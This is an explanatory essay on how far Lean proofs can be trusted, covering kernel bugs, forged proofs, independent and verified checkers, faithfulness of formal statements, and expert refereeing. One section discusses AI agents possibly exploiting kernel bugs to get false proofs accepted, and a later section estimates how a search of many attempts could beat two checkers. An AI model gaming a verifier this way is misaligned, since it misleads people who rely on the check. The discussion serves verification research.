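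A simpler check, printing the list of axioms a theorem depends on, can expose some forgeries. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short fake proof that relied on `native_decide`. This tactic runs compiled code, and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. The tactic adds an extra axiom to the theorem's list, so printing the list would have shown that the proof depended on more than the kernel.

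### Do AI agents exploit these bugs without being asked?

Brossard quotes de Moura as saying of the Collatz case that "this is going to keep happening", because AIs are so good at exploiting kernel bugs. When an AI system has to prove a hard theorem, looking for a bug might be easier than looking for a proof. The Lean Language Reference therefore classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", along with code written to deceive, and recommends the strictest checks for them.

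Breitner wrote on 3 December 2026 that this worry was still theoretical. He had not seen any AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. Breitner works on Lean and reviewed the Collatz fix, so he would probably hear of a known case. But an exploit could have gone unnoticed, and his observation is weak evidence of what later systems will do. Selsam's work shows that AI agents can produce such exploits when asked.

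On the Xena blog, Buzzard says he thinks Lean code can be strong evidence that a theorem is correct, but people have to run the tests first. He rejects both the view that a theorem with Lean code must be correct and the view that soundness bugs and AI cheating make Lean code nearly worthless as evidence.

### When are two checkers better than one?

Suppose that each of two checkers accepts one false proof in a thousand. It is tempting to multiply and conclude that only one false proof in a million gets past both. The correct formula is

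P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first misses).

Two checkers that each miss one false proof in a thousand will both miss only one in a million if their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by the first doesn't make a miss by the second more likely. If the second checker misses a fifth of the false proofs that the first one misses, the combined rate is one in 5,000, which is 200 times worse. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the rate stays at one in a thousand.

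Checkers for the same proof language tend to share mistakes. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, because its treatment of inductive types was translated from the official kernel's. nanoda, a separate program written in another programming language, still accepted the false proof based on the proposition test. Some cases may be easy to overlook no matter who writes the program.

Even two checkers with completely unrelated bugs may fail together when someone is searching for a proof that passes both. The figure of one in a thousand describes a particular supply of false proofs as much as it describes the checker. If the supply consists of honest mistakes, very few of them will happen to hit an obscure bug. Now suppose that an AI system tries to prove a false statement and submits a million different attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of passing both checkers. The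 chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

There is no valid proof for the system to find, so any attempt that passes is a false one.

A deliberate search can do much better than random attempts. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs with one bad expression, so it didn't depend on two rare accidents coinciding. Once somebody knows how to combine two bugs, the forged proof passes every time, however rare such proofs are among all false ones. The risk then depends on whether both checkers have an exploitable bug at the same time, and whether a single proof can exploit both.

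A second checker still makes an attack harder. The Collatz proof worked only because Kumar's copy of nanoda was out of date. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works if people keep their checkers up to date. A web version of Comparator now runs nanoda by default, and Lean's developers follow nanoda's updates daily.

### Is Lean's kernel too large?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the problem starts with Lean's design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published two days after Gopinathan's report, Paulson (2026) criticised the size of the kernel and the practice of storing proofs for others to check.

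Lean's kernel contains rules for inductive types. Paulson would instead derive inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic principles, such as those of set theory. The derivations are laborious, but they happen outside the kernel, so a mistake in them can't produce a contradiction.

Paulson also thinks that stored proofs are unnecessary. In the 1970s Robin Milner designed a programming language, ML, in which "theorem" can be a protected type. Only the kernel's functions can create a theorem, so the system can forget how it proved one as soon as it has done so. Lean keeps the whole term so that other programs can check it. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and in the Collatz case the spare car broke down as well. He did not know of a single case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's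 kernel. (He doesn't claim that his own system is perfect. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and he recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people who care most about soundness.)

De Moura's defence is that a stored proof can be checked by a kernel running as a separate process, out of reach of the code that produced the proof. In Milner's design, by contrast, the programming language has to prevent the rest of the program from forging theorems. Stored proofs also let different kernels check the same term, and de Moura argues in his slides that disagreements between them expose bugs that neither kernel would catch alone.

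The bugs that Selsam found after the Collatz case weaken Paulson's claim about independent checkers. nanoda caught every mistake in the first batch and both exploits of the equality shortcut. These results show that a second kernel can block false proofs that the first one accepts, though they aren't quite the cases Paulson was asking for. Selsam was already looking for faults in the official kernel, and nanoda didn't reveal a problem with a theorem that people believed. The burden that Paulson complains about is also real. De Moura says that the current way of running external kernels can't handle the libraries of more than a billion lines that some people are now proposing.

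Lean's developers have moved some way towards Paulson's view on the size of the kernel. Breitner thinks the theory of nested inductive types was always plausible, but he agrees that the kernel's bookkeeping for them made bugs more likely. In August he released a tool that can build any of Lean's inductive types from five very basic ones, which is close to the laborious construction Paulson had in mind. The tool also caught both exploits of the equality shortcut. Arthur Adjedj is working on simplifying the official kernel and on even simpler alternatives.

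### Checkers with proofs of their own correctness

By December the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of checkers, had 36 entries. Since October Lean has shipped with four additional kernels, and one command runs them all on a project. More checkers make shared bugs less likely but can't rule them out. Breitner thought the real fix was a checker proven never to accept a false statement.

At the end of July, Breitner first asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify every step it took in a simpler logical system. This would have established that each proof it accepted was sound, but not that the checker was sound in general. The modified checker handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. Breitner then sought a checker with one proof covering everything it could ever accept. The result was con-leche, which mathematicians later used on the Riemann proof.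 Claude wrote both the program and its correctness proof under his close supervision.

The correctness proof interprets each Lean type as a set, each term of that type as a member of the set, and the statement `False` as the empty set. It shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, such an interpretation exists for all of them. An accepted proof of `False` would therefore stand for a member of the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept one as long as the set theory is consistent and the computer does what the program specifies.

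This rules out programming mistakes like the Collatz bug in con-leche itself. It doesn't slow the checker down either, since con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime could still affect con-leche, because the compiler translates it into machine instructions and the runtime executes them. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and then proved that the Rust version, called con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. An error like the memory-counting bug would have to exist in both languages' compilers or runtimes to affect both checkers in the same way, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

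Carneiro started a similar project earlier. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a checker written in Lean, so that people could use Lean to prove things about it, and proved parts of it correct. The unfinished part of the proof included inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura thinks Carneiro would have found the bug while trying to complete the proof. In October he expected the verification to be finished within a few months.

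### What people still have to trust

The trusted base of a result is everything that must be correct for the verification to mean what people think it means. With con-leche, most of the checker's own code is no longer in the trusted base, because a proof covers it. The trusted base still includes the proof's assumptions and whatever checked the proof.

The first assumption is the consistency of set theory. Lean's logic is stronger than ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. *Lean4Lean* cites Carneiro's earlier result that Lean is consistent if ZFC remains consistent after adding any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a related result by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate between set theory with such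 cardinals and a close relative of Lean's logic. Mathematicians have worked with ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, but this doesn't prove that ZFC is consistent.

The assumption can't be removed because of Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Under this theorem, a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. Suppose Lean could prove, without extra assumptions, that con-leche never accepts a proof of `False`. If con-leche can check every valid Lean proof, Lean would then have proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. A stronger theory can prove that Lean is consistent, but then people have to trust the stronger theory, and Gödel's theorem applies to that theory too. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence in any case, because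 an inconsistent system can prove everything, including its own consistency.

Verifying con-leche is also somewhat circular in practice, because the official kernel checked its correctness proof. A bug in that kernel could have let a bad proof through, but only if the proof exploited the bug, by accident or on purpose. An unknown kernel bug therefore wouldn't by itself make con-leche unsound.

The compiler raises a further problem, which Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that it inserts a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code could notice the change, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker compiles this version once and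 then restores the original source code. The source code of the compiler and the login program now shows no sign of tampering, but every new version of the compiler still contains both changes.

A proof about con-leche's source code has the same limitation, because a compromised compiler could turn a correct checker into one that accepts a chosen false theorem. Using con-ron as well would force an attacker to compromise both Lean's compiler and Rust's, but people would then also rely on the Rust compiler and the verification tool for Rust.

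The operating system and the processor sit below the compilers, and Lean's documentation for Comparator includes both in the trusted base of its sandbox. Processors don't always behave as the models used in proofs assume. Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, notes that formal proofs gave no protection against Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws that came to light when researchers found such a mismatch. Running a check on several kinds of computer makes a hardware fault less likely to determine the result, but each computer still rests on its own assumptions.

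## Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Even a bug-free kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, because it checks only the formal version. Faithfulness means that a formal statement or proof has the same meaning as the informal one it should represent.

On Xena, Buzzard gives a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
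```

In words, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Adding the conditions a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 0 fixes it.

Anyone who tried to prove the false version would fail, and would probably notice why. An attempt to disprove it is more dangerous because it can succeed. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, imagine an AI system that overlooks the convention about 0 and produces a certified proof that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, because the statement as formalized is false.

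The mistake in Buzzard's example makes the statement too strong, since it also covers 0. A mistake can also make a statement too weak. If someone wrote n = 3 in place of n ≥ 3, the result would be a true theorem that Leonhard Euler worked on in the eighteenth century. Its proof would pass every check but establish far less than people thought. A failed attempt at a proof can therefore reveal that a statement is too strong, but a statement that is too weak can be proved without revealing the mistake. The situation is reversed for disproofs, because a statement that is too strong can be false even when the intended one is true.

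### When 1 divided by 0 is 0

Mathlib has to give the zeta function a value at 1, where the ordinary function has none. It sets most other undefined values to 0. In Lean, 1/0 = 0, and for natural numbers, 3 − 5 = 0. This causes no contradiction, because the theorem that x · (1/x) = 1 requires x ≠ 0. The convention also saves people from proving that a denominator isn't zero every time they write a fraction.

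Lean's convention that 1/0 = 0 changes whether some claims are true. "No real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is true in ordinary mathematics but false in Lean, where x = 0 is a solution. Similarly, Mathlib sets the derivative to 0 wherever a function has no derivative. The function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others therefore has derivative 0 everywhere in Lean, including at the jump. This makes "A function with derivative 0 everywhere is constant" false in Lean, unless the statement also requires the function to be differentiable.

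Mathlib's standard integral returns 0 for a function that has no finite integral, and this convention can make a claim easier to prove. Suppose a theorem about fluids is meant to show that a flow exists whose total energy stays below some limit, but the formal statement requires only that the integral for the energy stays below that limit. A flow with infinite energy would then qualify, because its integral would be 0. A careful statement also requires that the function being integrated has a finite integral.

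### Statements that need thousands of lines

Experts can usually find such mistakes when a statement is short and relies on definitions that others have reviewed. The Riemann hypothesis has such a statement. So does a weaker result that OpenAI released in October 2026, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the weaker result's formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own zeta function, which makes it hard to rig.

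Other statements need concepts that Mathlib doesn't have. The Hodge conjecture is, roughly, that certain features of a shape defined by polynomial equations always come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomials. Stating this precisely requires the cycle class map, which assigns a feature to each smaller shape, and Mathlib lacks it. Buzzard describes a proposed formal version for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean. In November 2026 that version relied on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, none of it a proof of the conjecture.

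The classification of finite simple groups is a larger case. Groups describe symmetries, and the finite simple groups are the ones from which all finite groups are built. The theorem lists them as some infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines, in more than 900 files, from an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means. Mathlib does not yet define most of the sporadic groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Tau Ceti's definitions of them carefully.

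Small error rates add up over many definitions. If each of the 26 definitions had an independent 2 per cent chance of describing the wrong group, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.98²⁶, or about 41 per cent.

Buzzard thinks the proof by Axiom's system is by far the strongest evidence that the formal statement says what people meant. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If the code described some other group in place of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and a sound kernel would accept no proof of it. The proof is much weaker evidence against a list that is too long, or a definition of "simple" that leaves some groups out, because either mistake would make the theorem easier to prove.

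### How much of OpenAI's release did Lean check?

OpenAI's October release raised the question of faithfulness hundreds of times at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) and Xena report that the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and withdrew three within a day. None of the three had Lean code. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised formalisations of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow hosts a catalogue of part of the release, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalised results "could have issues".

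Published counts of the Lean code seem to conflict. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports that Lean had checked the main result of 162 of 722 manuscripts (22 per cent). Two days later, Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42 per cent. In November, Buzzard wrote that around 45 per cent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, and also that 290 theorems did.

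These figures probably count different things. OpenAI sorted its papers into 372 families of results, and Fortnow's catalogue marks Lean code by family, not by paper. If the 162 are families, they make up 44 per cent of the total. If Leech and colleagues' 42 per cent is also a share of the 372 families, they counted about 156, which is close to 162. Buzzard's 45 per cent may be the same rate again. If it refers to papers instead, it means about 325 of them, including some whose code covers only part of the argument and perhaps some whose code OpenAI added after the release. The 290 are theorems, and a family can contain several. If the rates are by family, somewhat more than half of the families had no complete Lean check in early October.

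For roughly 38 of the 290 theorems (13 per cent), the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open in commutative algebra since 1960. Buzzard found that the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which he calls an impressive achievement in itself. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were complete.

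The 13 per cent is not an error rate for AI translation, because OpenAI never claimed that this code stated the main theorems. It also leaves out subtler mismatches, such as a main theorem with one wrong definition. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later Buzzard wrote that people still hadn't tested the release systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures. Whoever tests it will need to look for both kinds of mistake. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, and a conjecture is easier to refute if its formal version is too strong.

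### Erdős problems solved as written

Sometimes the informal question is itself unclear. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, often in a sentence or two, and AI systems have worked on many of them. One case of Problem 124 is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of 3, 4 and 7, using each power of a given number at most once. Erdős asked the same question about every set of starting numbers that meets a certain condition.

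The problem's difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power, since 3⁰ = 1. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, worked from a formal statement that counts 1 as a power and found a short proof. The proof doesn't cover the version that Erdős studied with three co-authors in 1996, which excludes 1. Erdős later posed the question again without making clear which version he meant, so Aristotle may or may not have answered it.

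Erdős's own wording of problem 728 was faulty, so mathematicians first had to reconstruct what he must have meant. AI systems solved the reconstructed problem in January 2026.

Questions with a yes-or-no answer bring a further risk. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes a system that works on Erdős problems from Formal Conjectures. One of its examples, a variant of problem 125, has the form

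answer(…) ↔ Q,

where Q is the question as a formal statement and the system must fill in the answer as well as the proof. "True" or "False" would settle the matter. But a system could also fill in Q itself. "Q if and only if Q" has a one-line proof and answers nothing, so somebody has to look at the answer as well as the verdict.

### A true theorem with a wrong proof

A valid Lean proof of a faithful statement establishes that the theorem is true, but not that the proof in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, begin with a school-level example. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this, based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the wrong factorization gives −1. The model found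 the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who knew only that the "translation" had compiled might have concluded that the original proof was right.

This can happen because the AI system revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and nothing in that loop compares the code with the written argument. If the written argument cannot be repaired, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

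Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper deals with an equation Nφ = F, where N measures how fast a function changes in a fixed direction on a torus, a surface like that of a ring doughnut. The lemma limits the size of the solution, N⁻¹F, in terms of F. Writing ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest value that F and its derivatives up to order r reach, the two versions are:

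- In the paper, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄.
- In Lean, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

C and K are constants that don't depend on F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper needs four extra derivatives of F and the Lean code needs five, so the Lean result is weaker.

Both proofs break F into waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. If m + 4 derivatives of F are under control, the wave with frequency k has size at most about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives multiplies this by up to |k|ᵐ, and solving the equation can multiply it by about |k| again, which leaves 1/|k|³. The number of frequencies of size around r grows in proportion to r, so the total is comparable to the sum of r · 1/r³ = 1/r² over all r, which is finite. The calculation in the Lean proof leaves 1/|k|⁴ instead. That sum is also finite, but it requires control of one more derivative of F.

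None of this suggests that the paper's bound is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper is correct. F has derivatives of every order, so the fifth always exists. But a mathematician who cites the four-derivative bound has to rely on the paper's own argument, because the matching Lean theorem is weaker.

Their other example is an estimate of the effect of pressure. The Lean code proves a different bound there, by a different argument. The paper cites a published theorem for one step, but the Lean proof uses an easier special case instead. As a result, its bound includes an extra quantity that depends on how sharply the flow varies.

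OpenAI described the code as formalisations of "the results presented in" its papers, which doesn't mean the code checks every lemma. Bastounis and colleagues are right that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review, but their examples don't weaken the case that the main theorem is true, since the Lean proof doesn't depend on the paper. A later explanation, such as Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, could also contain a mistake even though every kernel accepted the code it explains.

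### Is faithful translation harder than any computable problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem, which they summarise as saying that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem". Their example is an imaginary textbook with a list of polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. The author picks one of them, pₑ, and defines nₑ as the smallest n for which

pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

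has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then nₑ doesn't exist and the remark refers to nothing. Bastounis and colleagues require a faithful translator to translate the remark if nₑ exists and to refuse if it doesn't. With at least nine variables x₁, …, xₖ, no algorithm can always determine whether nₑ exists.

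Bastounis and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by how many limits an algorithm needs to solve it. Turing's problem of whether a program ever stops needs one. An algorithm can run the program for longer and longer, answering "it never stops" unless the program stops. Its answer eventually becomes correct and stays correct, although nobody may ever be sure that this has happened. The textbook problem needs two limits, one inside the other. By adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of nₑ, they construct versions that need three, four or any other number. "Any computational problem" in their summary means any problem that an algorithm can solve with some fixed number of limits.

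The theorem depends heavily on the requirement that the translator give a final answer for every possible text and never reply that it can't tell. Human mathematicians couldn't meet this standard either, unless they can do something that no algorithm can.

It must also find out whether nₑ exists before translating, which is more a matter of proof than of meaning. A translator could instead write the author's hidden assumption as a separate claim, "for some n there is no solution", and leave it for somebody to prove. A simple program could do this for every polynomial on the list, and Lean would accept each claim as well formed whether or not it was true. Bastounis and colleagues could fairly reply that a textbook with unproved assumptions is not verified. But the hard part is then proving the assumptions, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can settle every such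 question.

The theorem rules out a perfect translator for all conceivable texts, but it gives no estimate of how often AI systems mistranslate real ones. The example does show a practical danger that comes from the same kind of convention as 1/0 = 0. Suppose the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n. The equation always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so nₑ doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues give a Lean translation that uses `sInf`, a Mathlib function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Lean therefore takes nₑ to be 0 and rₑ to be 1, and accepts the proof. A reader who didn't know about `sInf` would see nothing wrong.

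### How can people test a formal statement?

The most direct test is to read the statement and its definitions, which can be far less work than reading a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, in which a reader could check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. The statements were labelled "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents had compared them with the originals and that people still needed to.

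Experts make mistakes when they write formal statements, and other experts can miss them for years. A 2025 paper on ReForm, an AI system for autoformalisation, reported errors of meaning in up to 38.5 per cent of the expert-written statements it examined. The same year, Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh reviewed miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition-style problems. They found that the formal version differed from the informal one in more than half of the problems, though some of the differences were simplifications. Both figures come from benchmarks at undergraduate level or below, so they are a poor guide to error rates in research mathematics, where definitions are harder but more people may look at the important ones.

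Readers of a short formal statement also have to trust the library that defines its terms. Klowden and Tao warn that somebody could subtly alter a key definition in Mathlib. For the Riemann proof, Sutherland ruled out a doctored copy of the library by comparing the copy used with the official one, but that comparison can't reveal a bad definition in the official library.

People can test a definition by proving things that ought to follow from it. The smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, has 7,920 members, and no other simple group has exactly that many. If someone proves in Lean that the group in Tau Ceti is simple and has 7,920 members, the definition must be right, even if nobody can follow how it constructs the group. The same test is much harder for the Monster, which has about 8 × 10⁵³ members. People can also check that at least one object satisfies a theorem's conditions. If the conditions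 contradict each other, the theorem applies to nothing, but Lean will still accept a proof of it. These tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for.

Another approach is for two people or AI systems to formalise the same statement separately and then prove in Lean that the versions are equivalent. This will not catch a mistake that both make, such as forgetting that ℕ contains 0. Equivalence also does not show that two statements have the same meaning, because any two statements that Lean can prove are equivalent. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many prime numbers", which a careless translator might swap. Both are theorems, so Lean can prove that one holds if and only if the other does. Proving that the definitions in the two versions agree is more informative.

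Translating the Lean code back into ordinary language lets people who don't know Lean compare it with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody then has to check the back-translation, which is the same problem in the other direction. Their objection concerns whole proofs, and for a single statement back-translation is still a useful first screen, as long as the translator has not seen the original. A model that sees the name `FermatsLastTheorem` may recite the famous theorem and leave out that the code allows 0, so it would help to remove names and comments first.

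AI systems can also judge faithfulness directly. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 declarations and around 500,000 lines of code. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Members of the Lean community then read some of the results, and Bastounis and colleagues quote their comments. Meta's paper listed 56 per cent of the target statements in one book as formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved about 60 per cent of it, which seemed to be exactly the part Mathlib already contained. These individual reports are not a random sample, but if McCarthy was right, the AI judges had approved wrong statements throughout that book.

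AI judges do better when they have to point to a specific mismatch. GPT-6 Astra took just over three minutes to find each of the two discrepancies in the Navier–Stokes code, and it gave line numbers for the first. The prompts had told it which part of the paper to examine and that the researchers suspected a problem, so this doesn't measure how often it would find discrepancies unaided. But a person can easily confirm a reported mismatch by putting the two formulas side by side, whereas confirming a report that everything matches requires comparing the whole text.

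## How well do experts find errors in proofs they read?

People had to rely on the model or on expert readers of the papers for the results in OpenAI's October release that had no complete Lean check. Mathematicians have relied on expert readers, mainly through peer review, since long before they had proof assistants. A journal editor sends a submitted paper to one or more referees, usually unpaid and anonymous specialists, who advise on whether to publish it.

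### What referees check

A referee judges whether a result is new, interesting and correctly proved. Checking the proof takes the most time, and referees don't always do it thoroughly. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson complained in *Desperately Seeking Mathematical Truth* (2008) that a typical referee reads the introduction and the theorems, glances at the proofs, and recommends publication if everything seems fine. That was one mathematician's impression, but when Christian Geist, Benedikt Löwe and Bart Van Kerkhove surveyed journal editors for a 2010 study, not all of the editors expected referees to check every proof in detail.

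Readers of published proofs don't necessarily catch the errors that remain. In a 2011 study, Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos interviewed nine mathematicians about how they read published proofs. The mathematicians mostly read to find ideas for their own work, and often trusted the journal and the author that the proof was correct.

Careful refereeing can find very subtle errors. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts how a referee found the gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, after newspapers around the world had announced his success. The referee, Nicholas Katz, was a colleague of Wiles at Princeton and had already attended a lecture course Wiles gave on the same material. He found the gap only when he went through the manuscript line by line and asked Wiles about each step he couldn't follow.

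### Experiments on mathematicians

Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians decide whether short arguments were valid proofs. When a step wasn't obvious, they wrote out a small proof of it, reasoned informally, or just tried examples. How strictly they read also depended on whether they thought a student or a mathematician had written the argument.

Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates as they judged six short arguments. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often than the students did, presumably to work out why one line followed from the other. The students spent more of their time on formulas. Even the mathematicians did not agree on which arguments were valid.

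In a larger study, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. It starts from the rule that, for k ≠ −1,

∫ xᵏ dx = xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) + c.

Since c can be any constant, one can subtract 1/(k + 1) from the right-hand side and write it as (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) + c. As k approaches −1, this fraction approaches ln x. The argument's conclusion, that ∫ x⁻¹ dx = ln x + c, is correct for positive x. But it rests on an unstated assumption that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, which is true here but not in general.

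About a quarter of the mathematicians judged the argument valid, and applied mathematicians did so more often than pure mathematicians. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when shown an objection other mathematicians had raised. This suggests that the mathematicians disagreed about how much a proof may leave out, so their disagreement can't be treated as an error rate. A proof assistant removes this kind of disagreement because its kernel will not accept the proof until somebody fills the gap.

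Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2009) also found that, in some situations, both students and researchers rated an argument as more persuasive when told it came from an expert mathematician. All these experiments used arguments short enough to read in one sitting, so they provide little evidence about how often referees miss errors in research papers, where readers may also have to stay alert for a hundred pages.

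### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls can fill more than π/√18 of space, or about 74 per cent. Grocers reach this density when they stack oranges in a pyramid. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 250 pages of argument and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data.

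The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of 12 referees under Gábor Fejes Tóth. After about four years, the panel reported that it was 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The referees had checked many individual steps and found them sound. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that they would not be able to certify the proof in future either, because they had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published the paper in 2005.

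In 2003 Hales started Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof in the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, which he estimated would take about 20 work-years. In 2010 Hales and colleagues published a list of errors in the original proof, none of which overturned the result. A team of more than 20 people finished the formal proof in August 2014. Checking one set of inequalities took around 5,000 hours of processor time. Flyspeck followed a reorganised version of the argument, so it shows that the conjecture is true but doesn't certify every line the referees had read.

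Formalisation now takes much less work. In 2016 the mathematician Maryna Viazovska solved the corresponding problem in eight dimensions, and soon afterwards she and several collaborators solved it in 24. A company called Math, Inc. gave its AI system Gauss only the 24-dimensional paper, and Gauss produced about 120,000 lines of Lean, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*. Viazovska's proofs don't depend on calculations as large as Hales's, so this isn't a direct measure of progress. Still, a journal that received a proof like Hales's today could realistically have it formalised instead of relying on a dozen referees.

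### Errors that nobody noticed

The Kepler referees at least knew what they had not managed to check. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described a more worrying experience in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied one of his papers in seminars and used it in their own work. In 1999–2000 he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma was false as stated. He replaced it with a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for the applications.

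Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem around 1990, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson released a counterexample. Simpson couldn't say where the original proof went wrong, so it wasn't clear whether the mistake was in the proof or in the counterexample. Voevodsky continued to believe the proof until 2013.

His explanation was that a technical argument "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check, and resembles arguments known to be correct. His two examples show that an error can go unnoticed through years of use by experts, but they don't show how common such errors are.

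### AI-written proofs that look right

AI systems can easily produce arguments that look correct and are hard to check. They also write well, which removes a clue that readers used to rely on. Terence Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would normally also be a terrible mathematical writer who emphasised the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal."

The First Proof challenge tested AI systems on research mathematics in February 2026. Eleven mathematicians released ten problems that had come up in their own work and kept the solutions private for nine days. When they tried AI models on the problems themselves, the models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). Several outside submissions looked credible at first but were in doubt almost as soon as the solutions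 were released. Experts expected to need days to vet all the submissions.

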